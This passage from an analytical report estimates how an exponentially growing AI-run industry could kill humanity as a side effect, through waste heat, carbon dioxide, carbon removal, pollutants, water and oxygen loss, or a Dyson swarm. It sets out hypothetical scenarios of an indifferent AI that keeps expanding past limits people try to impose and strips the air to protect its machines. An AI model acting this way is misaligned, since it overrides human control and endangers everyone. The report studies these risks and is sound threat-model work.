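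After that, SpaceX hopes a Moon base would let it add about a terawatt of AI computing every year. Its filing lists "Kardashev Type II status", a civilisation that uses the whole output of its star, as an eventual result. At a steady terawatt a year, it would take 20 years to match today's world energy use and 120,000 years to match the sunlight Earth absorbs (own estimate). To get much further, industry on the Moon would have to build more of itself.

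### By-products or a Dyson swarm?

Christiano accepts much of the "space is big" objection. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he guesses that an AI would gain only a billionth to a trillionth more resources by killing humans. He worries more about industrial by-products, which appear from the start of growth, than about a Dyson swarm, which comes late.

The growth paths can be used to test his view. Waste heat on Earth would equal 1% of absorbed sunlight at 1.2×10^15 W, about six doublings above today's energy use. A swarm that dimmed the Sun evenly by 1% would catch 3.8×10^24 W, more than 37 doublings above today's use. Waste heat would therefore reach 1% between 31 and 32 doublings before the dimming did, or almost 32 years earlier on the middle path and more than two and a half years earlier on the fast path (own estimates). The gap is the same if both percentages are 10%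 or 50%, and a thousandfold error in either power figure would shift it by only ten doublings.

A space industry that grew separately would probably not dim the Sun by 1% before heat from industry on Earth reached 1% of absorbed sunlight. Starting from a 100-ton lunar seed, it would need about 58 doublings, and it would have to double ten times as fast as industry on Earth to reach its threshold first (own estimate).

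Christiano is probably right about which danger comes first, but the comparison depends on where the energy comes from. Nuclear power, or power beamed down from space, adds its full heat to the Earth. Solar panels on the ground add much less, because the ground would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway. But panels on that scale would cover the land people live on. If an AI placed solar collectors in space close to the Earth, they could also shade the planet long before they dimmed the whole Sun.

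The order could also change if industry stopped growing on Earth after five or six doublings and kept growing only in space. An AI would have to accept some delay to do this, but its waste heat on Earth would stay at or below about 1% of absorbed sunlight. Other pollution might still do harm, but if it did not, loss of sunlight could become the first threat to human survival.

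## How much waste heat would make Earth unlivable?

Industry on Earth would have to use several hundred times as much energy as people use today before its heat alone threatened everyone's survival. Today's energy use adds about 0.04 W of heat to each square metre of the planet's surface, compared with about 2.7 W from human greenhouse gas emissions. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2025) gives both figures and derives a formula for the warming that a given amount of heat would cause, to estimate how long any technological species could keep growing on its home planet.

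### The energy balance

A planet keeps a steady temperature when it sends as much energy to space as it takes in. Sunlight reaches the Earth with a strength of S = 1,360 W for each square metre that faces the Sun directly. The Earth catches this light as a flat disc would, but spreads it over a sphere with four times the disc's area, so the average is S/4 = 340 W per square metre. It reflects a fraction A = 0.3, called its albedo, and absorbs the rest:

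S(1 − A)/4 = 238 W per square metre

Earth's surface emits infrared radiation at a rate of σT⁴, where T is its temperature in kelvin and σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67×10^-8 W per square metre per K⁴. At today's average of 288 K (15 °C), this is 390 W per square metre. Greenhouse gases absorb much of it and send half of what they absorb back down, so only a fraction τ escapes to space. Today 238 W per square metre escapes, so τ is about 0.61.

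Call today's temperature T0. Before machines add any heat, the balance is

S(1 − A)/4 = τσT0⁴

If machines add Q watts per square metre, the surface warms until it reaches a temperature T at which

S(1 − A)/4 + Q = τσT⁴

Dividing the second equation by the first removes τ and σ:

(T/T0)⁴ = 1 + 4Q/((1 − A)S)

Taking the fourth root, and writing ΔT for the warming T − T0, gives Balbi and Lingam's formula:

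ΔT/T0 = (1 + 4Q/((1 − A)S))^(1/4) − 1

If Q is 42 W per square metre, it equals 17.6% of the 238 W per square metre the Earth absorbs from the Sun. The fourth root of 1.176 is about 1.041, so the temperature rises by about 4.1% of 288 K, or 12 K (a rise of 12 °C). For small amounts of heat, the formula gives about 0.3 K of warming per watt per square metre.

Q covers only energy that would otherwise have stayed in coal, oil, uranium or the hydrogen used in fusion. Solar panels on the ground need a separate calculation.

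### Three levels of warming and their dates

Balbi and Lingam single out warming of 6 K, 12 K and 42 K. The 6 K figure comes from a 2018 study by Strona and Bradshaw, who modelled how the loss of one species leads to the loss of others that depend on it. In their models, rapid warming of about 6 K was enough for biodiversity to collapse worldwide. The 12 K figure comes from Sherwood and Huber's 2010 work on heat stress, which suggests that large parts of the land would become too hot and humid for people and most other mammals.

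A warming of 42 K would bring the average surface temperature to 330 K, or 57 °C. Around that temperature, many climate models enter a moist greenhouse state, in which water vapour reaches the upper atmosphere instead of freezing out lower down. Sunlight then splits the water and the hydrogen escapes to space, so the oceans gradually disappear. *The Moist Greenhouse is Sensitive to Stratospheric Temperature* (2018) gives about 4.5 billion years for the loss of an ocean's worth of water, so people would die of the heat long before the oceans were gone.

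The table gives the waste heat required for each level of warming, calculated with the formula, and the date when each growth path would produce that much heat. The figures are this report's estimates and assume that all the energy comes from fuels or nuclear power on Earth and that growth starts in October 2026.

| Warming | Waste heat (W per square metre) | Multiple of today's energy use | Slow path | Middle path | Fast path |
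|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 K | 20 | 500 | about 2340 | late 2035 | July 2027 |
| 12 K | 42 | 1,100 | about 2380 | late 2036 | August 2027 |
| 42 K | 172 | 4,300 | about 2450 | late 2038 | October 2027 |

Neither of the two lower levels would cause extinction by itself. People might still grow food after wild ecosystems collapsed, and a warming of 12 K would leave some cool places near the poles and on high ground. At an average of 57 °C, people could not live outdoors anywhere. On the middle path, waste heat reaches the amount needed for 57 °C only three years after it reaches the amount needed for 6 K of warming.

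### Why the real warming would be greater

The formula uses a fixed value for τ, the share of the surface's radiation that escapes to space. But τ falls as the Earth warms, because warmer air holds more water vapour, a greenhouse gas. Melting ice also exposes darker land and sea, which absorb more sunlight. Balbi and Lingam acknowledge that their formula probably underestimates the warming and therefore gives dates that are too late.

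One way to include these feedbacks is to use the climate's measured and modelled response to carbon dioxide. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about 3.9 W per square metre and eventually warms the Earth by about 3 °C (likely range 2.5 to 4 °C). That is 0.77 °C of warming per watt per square metre, two and a half times what the formula gives.

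At that rate, 12 K of warming takes only about 16 W per square metre, or 400 times today's energy use (own estimate; the IPCC's likely range gives 300 to 470 times). Earth reaches the threshold 50 years earlier on the slow path, but only 17 months earlier on the middle path and six weeks earlier on the fast path. If industry doubles quickly, even a large error in the climate science changes the date very little.

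Climate simulations of industrial heat cover much smaller amounts. In *Integrating anthropogenic heat flux with global climate models* (2009), the atmospheric scientist Mark Flanner added waste heat to a global climate model. The heat averaged only 0.028 W per square metre worldwide, but 0.39 W over the continental United States and 0.68 W over western Europe. According to UCAR's *Anthropogenic Heat Flux*, a web page that accompanies his data, the regional heat was up to 40% of the local effect of carbon dioxide. Flanner found no statistically significant continental-scale warming at the heat levels of the time or at those he projected for 2040, but one scenario for 2100 produced warming of 0.4 to 0.9 °C.

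Balbi and Lingam checked their formula against Flanner's results for the United States and western Europe in 2100. For 1.2 W of waste heat per square metre, the formula gives 0.36 K of warming, and his simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 K. This agreement supports the formula only modestly, because the formula describes the whole planet and heat released over one region spreads well beyond it.

Science News' *Human-made waste heat warms climate* describes a later simulation in which waste heat warmed parts of the United States, Canada and China by as much as 0.5 to 0.8 degrees in winter. The greatest warming occurred outside the places that used the energy, because the heat disturbed large-scale winds, which brought warmer air to some regions and cooler air to others, including western Europe.

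*Estimating global warming from anthropogenic heat emissions* (Steiglechner, 2018) compared models of increasing complexity and found that present waste heat warms the planet as a whole by 0.010 to 0.016 K, or 0.3 to 0.5 K per watt per square metre (own estimate, using his figure of 0.034 W per square metre). The top of this range is above what the basic formula gives, but the whole range is below the IPCC's figure. A tenfold increase in waste heat added another 0.1 to 0.2 K, though the simulated climate was still warming when he took that reading. The IPCC's sensitivity may therefore be somewhat too high for waste heat at today's scale. None of these studies simulated anything near the several-hundredfold increase that would endanger people.

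*Nanomedicine, Volume I* (Freitas, 1999) gives a much lower limit. To work out how many microscopic robots the planet could support, Freitas estimated that machines could release at most about 10^15 W of heat, or 50 times today's energy use, without seriously disturbing the climate. If working nanorobots gave off ten million watts per cubic metre, the world could have about 100 billion kilograms of them, or 10 kg for each of ten billion people. The middle path would reach Freitas's heat limit in 2032 (own estimate).

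At 10^15 W, the warming would be 0.6 K by Balbi and Lingam's formula and 1.5 K by the IPCC's sensitivity (own estimates). Freitas was trying to preserve the present environment, and people could survive well beyond his limit. He also considered how far greenhouse gases could be reduced so that machines could release more heat. Even with no atmosphere, machines could release only about 2×10^16 W, a little more than four doublings from 10^15 W, before the surface became warmer than it is now.

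### When the climate loses its balance

The IPCC's figure applies to warming of a few degrees. Above some temperature, each extra watt causes much more warming than the last, and past a further point the warming may not stop until the Earth has lost its oceans. Scientists have studied this mostly because the Sun is slowly getting brighter, but heat from machines would push the climate in the same direction.

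Water vapour limits how much heat the Earth can radiate. When there is enough of it, the air becomes opaque to all the infrared radiation from the surface, and heat can leave only from high in the atmosphere, where the temperature hardly changes as the surface gets hotter. *Increased insolation threshold for runaway greenhouse processes on Earth like planets* (Leconte, Forget and colleagues, 2013) puts the maximum that air saturated with water vapour can radiate at about 282 W per square metre. The Earth now absorbs 238 W per square metre, which is 44 W below that limit. That difference is almost exactly the amount that warms the planet by 12 K in the simple formula. If a planet with saturated air takes in more heat than it can radiate, it keeps heating until its water has evaporated, a process called a runaway greenhouse.

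Air is not saturated everywhere. Dry air sinks over the subtropics, and heat escapes there faster than the limit for saturated air would allow. Leconte and colleagues included this effect in a three-dimensional climate model and raised the sunlight step by step. The simulated climate remained steady until average sunlight passed 375 W per square metre, about 10% above today's 341 W. Above that level, it kept warming.

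The extra 10% of sunlight is 34 W per square metre, of which the Earth would absorb about 24 W. This is less than the 44 W to spare because a hotter Earth also reflects less sunlight. Machines giving off 24 W per square metre would use 600 times as much energy as humanity does now (own estimate, assuming the climate responds to their heat as it does to absorbed sunlight).

Popp, Schmidt and Marotzke (2016), in *Transition to a Moist Greenhouse with CO2 and solar forcing*, got a different result with another model, which simulated a planet covered entirely in ocean. With between 3% and 5% more sunlight, changes in tropical clouds caused the planet's average temperature to jump from about 298 K to above 330 K, where it stabilized. The planet stayed hot when the extra sunlight was reduced from 5% to 3%, so partially shutting down industry after such a jump might not undo it. But the model planet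 started out about 6 K warmer than Earth, and Popp and colleagues say that the real Earth would need a larger forcing to make the same jump.

In a third model, by Wolf and Toon, the Earth entered a moist greenhouse once sunlight increased by 12.5%, according to *Climate Sensitivity to Carbon Dioxide and Moist Greenhouse threshold of Earth-like planets* (2019). The change was also abrupt, and *Constraints on Climate and Habitability for Earth-like Exoplanets* (2017) describes a spike in climate sensitivity during the transition.

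The last two columns below are this report's estimates, on the same assumption as before.

| Model | What happens | Extra sunlight | Equivalent waste heat (W per square metre) | Multiple of today's energy use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popp and colleagues (ocean planet) | Jump to above 330 K | 3–5% | 7–12 | 180–300 |
| Leconte and colleagues | No steady temperature | 10% | 24 | 600 |
| Wolf and Toon | Moist greenhouse | 12.5% | 30 | 750 |
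| Balbi and Lingam's formula | 330 K | n/a | 172 | 4,300 |

The formula's figure for 42 K of warming is therefore probably several times too high. Extrapolating linearly from the IPCC's climate sensitivity gives 1,400 times today's energy use for the same warming, which also looks too high. The extrapolation becomes unreliable somewhere between 12 K and 27 K above today's temperature, where sensitivity starts to rise in the three climate models.

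The exact threshold is uncertain. *Inner Edge Habitable Zone Limits Around Main Sequence Stars* (2024) reports that published estimates for a runaway greenhouse fell from 41% more sunlight in 1993 to about 11% more in 2013. In the model of *The effect of high nitrogen pressures on the habitable zone* (2020), a planet orbiting our Sun enters a runaway greenhouse without first passing through a stable moist greenhouse. Whether a moist greenhouse comes first makes a big difference to what happens to the oceans, but an average temperature of 57 °C would already kill anyone without artificial cooling.

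### Solar panels on the ground

Solar panels add heat only by darkening the surface beneath them, so that it absorbs light it would have reflected. If panels with albedo A_s supply P watts per square metre, averaged over the whole Earth, then in Balbi and Lingam's model the added heat is

Q_s = P(A − A_s)/(1 − A_s)

For perfectly black panels, A_s is zero and the added heat is 30% of the power supplied. An industry running on such panels could use about 3,500 times today's energy before it warmed the Earth by 12 K, compared with 1,100 times if it ran on nuclear power (own estimate, without feedbacks). The difference is less than two doublings of energy use.

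The equation also underestimates the heat from solar power, because it assumes that panels turn all the light they absorb into useful energy. A panel that reflected 10% of the light and turned 20% into electricity would add about as much heat as it supplied in electricity (own estimate). This assumes the surroundings reflect 30%, the average for the planet. Much of that reflection comes from clouds, so panels would add less heat on dark forest or sea and more on bright desert sand.

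Steiglechner concludes that switching to renewable energy without nuclear power would remove the warming from waste heat, however much energy production grew. This is reasonable for energy use close to today's, but it cannot be true for a planet covered in solar panels. If perfectly black panels covered the Earth and no clouds blocked the sunlight, they would absorb all 340 W of sunlight per square metre instead of the 238 W that Earth absorbs now. The surface temperature would rise by a factor of (1/0.7)^(1/4) = 1.093, from 288 K to 315 K.

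That is 27 K of warming before any feedbacks. The added heat, 102 W per square metre, is also about four times the amount beyond which Earth's temperature no longer stabilises in Leconte and colleagues' model, so the warming would continue past 27 K. At most, the panels could supply 8,500 times today's energy use (own estimate). To grow further, industry on Earth would have to burn fuel or bring in energy from space, and all of that energy would become added heat.

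### Would the oceans boil?

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculate that if world energy use grew by 15% a year, waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to 100 °C in 67 years. They chose 15% because data centres' electricity use has been growing at about that rate. But data centres use only a small share of the world's energy, so if only their use kept growing at 15%, they would take about a century to produce that much heat (own estimate). Smith works for Blue Origin, which wants to put data centres in orbit, so he has an interest in the paper's conclusion that growth must move into space.

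Boiling the oceans away would take much more heat than warming them to 100 °C. The Earth has about 1.4×10^21 kg of water. Heating a kilogram of cold seawater to 100 °C takes about 0.4 million joules, and turning it into steam takes another 2.3 million. Boiling away the oceans therefore takes about 4×10^27 J (own estimate). By Nachtrieb and Smith's figures, fusing all the deuterium (a heavy form of hydrogen) in seawater would release about 4,000 times as much energy.

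The greater obstacle to boiling the oceans is the time it would take. If the Earth took in 10^17 W more than it radiated, an excess equal to most of the sunlight it absorbs, the oceans would last about 1,200 years. Continued doubling would shorten this. On the middle path, if all the heat stayed on Earth, the machines would have released enough to boil the oceans by late 2048. By then they would be giving off more than 700 times as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the Sun (own estimates), and any remaining machines would have to work in hot, high-pressure steam.

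The oceans would mostly evaporate from the surface rather than boil, because the growing weight of steam above them would raise their boiling point. In *First exploration of the runaway greenhouse transition with a GCM*, a 2023 simulation, vapour and thick cloud fill the air until no ocean is left, and the planet heats up further only once it is dry.

People would be dead long before the oceans boiled. Wind and waves quickly mix heat through only the top layer of the ocean, typically some tens of metres deep, while the deep ocean takes centuries to warm. Warming a layer 50 metres deep by 12 K takes about 1.3×10^24 J, one three-thousandth of the energy needed to boil the oceans. If industry suddenly began to release a constant 42 W per square metre, the surface would warm by about 5 K in the first year and 11 K within five years (own estimates, assuming a 50-metre layer over the whole planet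 and no feedbacks). Land has no such layer to heat, so it would warm faster.

The same layer of water delays the dates in the first table. On the same assumptions, the surface would reach 12 K of warming about 14 months later on the middle path and four months later on the fast path. Industry would keep growing during the delay. By the time the surface had warmed by 12 K on the fast path, industry would already be releasing almost 17 times the heat needed to cause that warming.

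### Would efficient machines avoid the heat?

If today's AI chips reached the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, the same power could run up to 250 million times as much computing. Computing could then double about 28 times without producing any extra heat.

Reversible computing could go further by avoiding most of these erasures. A reversible computer keeps a copy of its answer and then runs its intermediate steps backwards, so it has little left to erase. In theory, the heat from each step can be as small as the designer likes. But producing less heat requires slower steps, so the computer needs more hardware to do the same work in the same time. It also still has to erase the errors it makes.

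Other industries have less room than computing to become more energy-efficient. Extracting a kilogram of iron from its ore takes at least about 7 million joules, and a good modern steelworks uses only about three times that. Building more factories, power plants and robots requires processing a great deal of metal, and better chips don't reduce the energy this takes.

Even large efficiency gains would only postpone the limit if industry kept growing exponentially. A tenfold cut in the heat from each unit of output would allow 3.3 more doublings of output, which would take 116 years on the slow path, a little over three years on the middle path and 14 weeks on the fast path (own estimate). Balbi and Lingam likewise find that a tenfold cut in waste heat changes their dates only modestly. Nachtrieb and Smith write that efficiency "cannot bypass" the limit, which is too strong if an AI eventually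 has all the computing it wants, since better machines would then let it use less power. But an AI that always has a use for more computing would have little reason to stop adding machines while each was useful enough to justify the power it used.

Freitas thought people might also cancel out the gains from reversible computing by insisting on a stricter limit of about 10^13 W to protect the environment. They could do so only if they were still able to impose such a limit. An indifferent AI would use more efficient chips to do more computing with the same power. Any delay gained from efficiency would help people only if industry used the extra years to move its growth off the Earth.

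## How could AI industry change the air and water?

Waste heat depends on industry's current energy use, whereas carbon dioxide and many other pollutants build up over years. These pollutants have longer to do harm before heat becomes dangerous if industry grows slowly, but if industry doubles every month, heat would usually kill people first.

### Carbon dioxide from fossil fuels

AI's emissions are small so far. According to the International Energy Agency's *AI and climate change*, generating electricity for data centres releases about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Burning fuel of all kinds releases about 35 billion tonnes. Alex de Vries-Gao, who studies the side effects of digital technology, estimates that AI alone caused up to 80 million tonnes of emissions in 2025, iAfrica reports.

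Coal provides about 30% of the energy for data centres, according to The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025). That year, the IEA expected data centres to emit 300 million tonnes a year by 2035. Its newer projection is about 350 million, according to Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. Electricity use rose by 17% across all data centres in 2025 and by 50% in those that focus on AI, as Jones (2026) reports in *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds*.

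The amount of coal in the ground sets a rough upper limit on carbon dioxide emissions. Freitas's *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000) puts the carbon in all the world's coal, including undiscovered deposits, at 1–2×10^16 kg. Data centres would take 200,000 years at their present rate to emit even the lower amount. If all 10^16 kg burned and the gas stayed in the air, carbon dioxide would rise from about 425 parts per million (ppm) to about 5,100. The added gas would trap an extra 14 W per square metre and, by the IPCC's climate sensitivity, warm the Earth by about 11 °C (own estimates).

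The table shows when each growth path would use up that coal if industry got all its energy from it. The figures are this report's estimates and assume that no carbon dioxide leaves the air.

| Path | Coal runs out | Energy use by then | Waste heat (W per square metre) | Heat trapped by added carbon dioxide (W per square metre) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | about 2155 | 13 times today's | 0.5 | 14 |
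| Middle | mid-2035 | 430 times today's | 17 | 14 |
| Fast | late 2027 | 5,100 times today's | 200 | 14 |

On the slow path, the sea would have time to absorb perhaps half of the carbon dioxide, but the rest would still trap about 20 times as much heat as industry released. On the middle path, carbon dioxide would cause more warming than waste heat until early 2035. Together, they would be enough for 12 K of warming at about 170 times today's energy use, compared with 400 times for waste heat alone. This would bring the date forward by 15 months (own estimates). On the fast path, carbon dioxide would hardly matter.

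This is close to a worst case. The coal that can be mined profitably today contains only about a fifteenth as much carbon, enough for another 2.5 °C of warming (own estimate). Mines, railways and boilers also take time to build, and an AI might be able to build up solar power faster.

The carbon dioxide itself would not poison people. A level of 5,100 ppm is just above the American workplace limit for an eight-hour day, while 40,000 ppm is immediately dangerous. Reaching 40,000 ppm would take four times as much carbon as Freitas's upper figure for coal. Limestone contains far more, and cement works already release carbon dioxide from it, but releasing enough to reach that level would take as much energy as humanity uses in 2,000 years (own estimates).

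### Carbon dioxide as a building material

AI industry might also take carbon out of the air to use as a building material. Diamond and carbon fibre are strong and light, and the designs for molecular machines that Freitas lists are 20% to 58% carbon by weight. But plants need carbon dioxide, and wheat, rice and many other crops barely grow when the air contains only about 150 ppm of it, though maize and sugar cane can cope with less. Lowering carbon dioxide from 425 to 150 ppm would mean removing about 6×10^14 kg of carbon, roughly half the mass of everything humans have built.

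Coal would be a more convenient source of carbon than air for most purposes. The world's coal contains at least ten times as much carbon as the air, in concentrated form, and it supplies energy when it burns. To get one kilogram of carbon from the air, a machine has to process nearly 5,000 cubic metres of air (own estimate) and then use at least 33 million joules to split the carbon from the oxygen. But air is everywhere, so a solar-powered machine could build more machines on the spot, much as a plant grows.

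Freitas assumes that molecular manufacturing would use about 100 million joules per kilogram. If removing carbon took that much energy per kilogram, reaching 150 ppm would take as much energy as humanity uses in about 95 years. Removal would also cool the Earth by 4 or 5 °C, which would give an AI with overheating machines a second reason to do it. Even allowing for this cooling, industry on the middle path would have to use about 12% of its energy to remove carbon to reach 150 ppm before its waste heat was enough for 12 K of warming. On the fast path, waste heat would reach that level first even if industry used all its energy to remove carbon (own estimates).

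The sea would replace some of the carbon dioxide that machines took from the air. It holds about 40 times as much carbon as the air does, and it gives off more carbon dioxide when the level in the air falls. Only the surface layer responds within a year or so, and it could replace less than a fifth of the loss. The deep sea would take centuries, but it would eventually replace about four-fifths. To keep the air at 150 ppm for that long, machines would have to remove around five times as much carbon in total as they would if the sea released none (own estimates).

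Dead vegetation would also return carbon to the air. Plants take up about 1.2×10^14 kg of carbon a year, and decay and breathing return about the same amount. If plants stopped growing, machines would at first have to remove carbon faster than that to keep the level in the air falling. That amount is slightly more than the mass of all the materials people now mine and harvest each year, so removing it would take a very large industry, though one well within reach of the middle path.

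Freitas also considers a much faster route, in which microscopic machines float in the air and copy themselves using sunlight and the carbon around them. At the rate he calculates, they could bring carbon dioxide down to 150 ppm in about 80 days (own estimate). Freitas gives 72 days for using up all the carbon, but he underestimates the amount of carbon in the air by about a third. The machines would block out the Sun long before then, so crops would fail from darkness first.

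### Industrial pollutants

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Berkeley AI researcher Andrew Critch and mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, describes a machine economy in which pollution contributes to human extinction. In this scenario, robots outcompete people, solar panels replace farmland, and toxic pollution rises in some regions because it does not harm the machines. Most of the remaining people starve or die of other side effects. Pollution is more plausible as one of several causes than as the only one, because most known pollutants would have to increase enormously to kill everyone.

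Chip factories use **fluorinated gases** to etch silicon and clean equipment. One of them, sulphur hexafluoride, also insulates high-voltage switches. Over a century, it traps more than 20,000 times as much heat as the same mass of carbon dioxide. Warming of 12 K would take about 700 million tonnes of it, which is less than half the mass of steel the world makes in a year. The world emits only about 9,000 tonnes a year, so reaching that amount would take about 80,000 years at today's rate. It would also take about four times the fluorine in known reserves of fluorspar, the main ore. If emissions rose in step with energy use on the middle path, industry would be using 55,000 times today's energy before enough gas built up (own estimates), and direct heating would already have killed everyone.

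**Rocket exhaust.** Chlorine and soot from rockets damage the ozone layer, which blocks most of the Sun's harmful ultraviolet light. *Near-future rocket launches could slow ozone recovery* (Revell et al., 2025) modelled about 2,000 launches a year, eight times as many as in 2024. In the model, ozone fell by about 0.3% worldwide and by up to 4% over Antarctica in spring.

Some people would survive even much greater ozone losses. In *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?* (2009), Newman and colleagues simulated a world without a ban on ozone-destroying chemicals. By 2065, two-thirds of the ozone was gone, and the ultraviolet light that causes sunburn had more than doubled in northern summers. If damage rose in proportion to launches, it would take nearly half a million rocket launches a year to destroy that much ozone (own estimate).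 People could protect themselves with clothing and shelter, though crops and sea life would suffer. Starship's methane engines produce no chlorine, so its launches should do less damage than the same number of solid-fuel rocket launches.

**Burning satellites.** *Metals from spacecraft reentry in stratospheric aerosol particles* (Murphy et al., 2023) found that about 10% of the larger sulphuric acid particles sampled high in the atmosphere contained aluminium and other metals from burned-up spacecraft. SpaceX's planned million satellites would add far more. If each weighed 2.5 tonnes and burned up after five years, half a million tonnes would fall into the atmosphere every year. If a third of that were aluminium, it could form about 300,000 tonnes of aluminium oxide (own estimates).

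*Investigating the Potential Atmospheric Accumulation and Radiative Impact of the Coming Increase in Satellite Reentry Frequency* (Maloney et al., 2025) modelled the effects of satellites releasing 10,000 tonnes of aluminium oxide a year as they re-enter the atmosphere. In the model, parts of the upper atmosphere warmed by up to 1.5 °C. Thirty times as much, or 300,000 tonnes a year, could seriously disturb the ozone layer, but it would probably not threaten people's survival through climate change. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo released about 50 times that larger mass in sulphur dioxide and cooled the Earth by only about half a degree.

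**Toxic metals.** Mercury spreads around the world through the air. Workers who for years breathe air containing about 25 micrograms of mercury per cubic metre can develop tremors, but ordinary outdoor air contains roughly 1/17,000 of that amount (own estimate). Mercury builds up in fish, so seafood would become unsafe long before the air did. Metals in soil and rivers could make industrial regions deadly, but some places would stay clean as long as industry was small enough for people to tolerate its heat.

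A new chemical might do more harm than any of these. Suppose a gas killed people at one part per million and never broke down. Filling the atmosphere to that level would take about 2×10^13 kg, eight times what the world's chemical industry makes in a year. An industry 100 times larger could leak that much in eight years if 1% of its output escaped as this gas, while its heat alone would warm the Earth by only 1 to 3 °C (own estimates). Pollution could therefore kill people before heat does, but this scenario is very speculative. Many poisonous gases are poisonous because they react easily, so they tend to break down or wash out of the air. Sealed shelters with good filters could also keep people alive for some time.

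### Fresh water

Cooling AI data centres and generating their electricity already uses a lot of water in some places. De Vries-Gao estimates that AI consumed about 765 billion litres in 2025, more than the world's demand for bottled water, according to iAfrica. In February 2026, people in Johor, a Malaysian state with many data centres, protested against the industry's water use, Eco-Business reports. Worldwide, 765 billion litres is about one five-thousandth of the water people take from rivers, lakes and wells each year (own estimate). The water that evaporates falls again as rain, but it can fall somewhere else, so a town whose reservoir or aquifer fills slowly can still run short.

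A much larger AI industry could use up the world's rivers. If its machines shed all their heat by evaporating fresh water, they would need the rivers' entire flow once they used about 150 times as much energy as the world does today. On the middle path, industry reaches that level in early 2034, before its heat becomes deadly everywhere (own estimates).

AI industry would have little reason to use up fresh water, because it could use seawater. Even removing the salt first would take less than 1% of the energy the water carries away when it evaporates. People could also desalinate seawater. Producing drinking water for eight billion people would take about three billion watts, the output of three large power stations, and replacing all irrigation water would take about 5% of today's energy use (own estimates). People would still need access to the coast, pipelines and electricity, so water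 shortages would be most dangerous after they had lost control of those.

### Oxygen and corrosion

Ordinary industry could not burn enough fuel to use up the oxygen in the air. The air contains about 1.1×10^18 kg of oxygen, and Freitas calculates that burning every living thing would consume only 0.5% of it. Burning all the coal, oil and undersea methane in his highest estimates would consume about 15%, though later estimates for methane are much lower. With 15% less oxygen, people at sea level would get as much as people now get at 1,300 metres, a lower altitude than Denver's. The carbon dioxide from that burning would warm the Earth by about 16 °C (own estimates).

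Industry would have to remove around half the oxygen in the air to put everyone on Earth in serious danger. Air at sea level would then have as little oxygen as air at 5,500 metres, which is higher than any permanent town. Iron in rocks can absorb oxygen, but machines would have to grind up the land to a depth of about 250 metres to expose enough iron (own estimate). Metal production separates metals from the oxygen in their ores, so smelters could add oxygen to the air if they ran on electricity instead of coal.

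An AI could also remove oxygen deliberately. If it did so to protect its machines, the deaths would still be a side effect. Half the air's oxygen, stored as a liquid, would cover the planet to a depth of about a metre. Separating and liquefying it would take roughly as much energy as humanity uses in 900 years. Even if industry on the middle path spent all its energy on this from the start, it would not finish until early 2036, when its waste heat would already be enough for more than 12 K of warming (own estimates).

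A chemical reaction might remove oxygen from the air with much less energy. The chemists Gilbert Lewis and Merle Randall pointed out in their 1923 textbook *Thermodynamics and the Free Energy of Chemical Substances* that oxygen, nitrogen and seawater could in principle turn into dilute nitric acid. They hoped that no catalyst for this reaction would ever arise in nature. Nobody knows of one that would work on a large scale.

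Some writers think machines would change the air because oxygen and moisture corrode them. *Substrate Needs Convergence* proposes that a self-sufficient population of machines would evolve until it made the Earth uninhabitable for living things. *The convergent dynamic we missed* argues that no AI would need to have this goal, because selection would favour whatever helps machine parts last and multiply. One of its examples is that silicon and chips need conditions very different from ours. Manufacturers melt silicon at more than 1,400 °C, for instance.

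But manufacturers can create the conditions they need inside their equipment without changing the environment outside. They melt silicon in furnaces, and chip plants keep their most delicate steps in a vacuum or in dry nitrogen. Paint, coatings and resistant metals control most other corrosion, and oxygen helps to protect aluminium and stainless steel by forming a thin film on their surfaces. NACE International, an association of corrosion engineers, estimated in 2016 that corrosion costs about 3.4% of world output. On the middle path, industry would grow by 3.4% in less than three weeks (own estimate).

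Drying the air would be even harder than removing its oxygen, because the sea replaces the moisture about every nine days. Condensing water as fast as it evaporates would require removing about 4×10^16 W of heat, 2,000 times the world's current energy use (own estimate).

Selection would also tend to favour sealing individual factories against air and moisture over removing oxygen from the whole planet. A sealed factory benefits its owner at once, while removing the planet's oxygen would benefit every machine on it, including those of rivals that did none of the work. Machines that work best without air or moisture could also go to the Moon, which has almost no air.

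## What would happen if solar collectors took the sunlight?

Industry in space could kill everyone on Earth by capturing sunlight before it reaches the planet. It would do this with a Dyson swarm, a group of solar collectors that orbit the Sun separately. Each collector starts producing power as soon as it is in place.

The physicist Freeman Dyson described the idea in 1960, in *Search for artificial stellar sources of infrared radiation*. He pointed out that growth of 1% a year would make industry 10^12 times larger within 3,000 years. He considered spreading Jupiter's material into a shell two or three metres thick at twice Earth's distance from the Sun. Taking Jupiter apart would use as much energy as the Sun gives off in 800 years. Mercury is a much easier source of material, because taking it apart would use only about 80 minutes of the Sun's output (own estimate).

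### Taking Mercury apart

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) examines whether a civilisation could send self-copying probes to every galaxy within reach. It calculates that launching small probes would take at most six hours of the Sun's energy. To collect that energy, the civilisation would first need a Dyson swarm, a large group of solar collectors orbiting the Sun, so the paper also calculates how quickly machines could build one from Mercury.

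Their collectors are large, light mirrors that focus sunlight on heat engines or solar cells. A sphere around the Sun at Mercury's distance, 5.8×10^10 m, has an area of 4.2×10^22 square metres. Half of Mercury's mass would cover it with 3.9 kg per square metre, enough for a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. The first collectors power the mining and launching of material for the next ones, so the swarm grows exponentially. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that:

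- the machines start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury;
- collectors deliver a third of the energy they catch back to Mercury;
- a tenth of that energy throws material into space, at nine million joules per kilogram, and the rest goes on processing or is lost;
- half of the material is suitable for collectors;
- it takes five years to turn material into collectors and move them into the right orbits.

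On these assumptions, Mercury is gone after 31 years and 85 days, and most of its mass leaves in the last four years.

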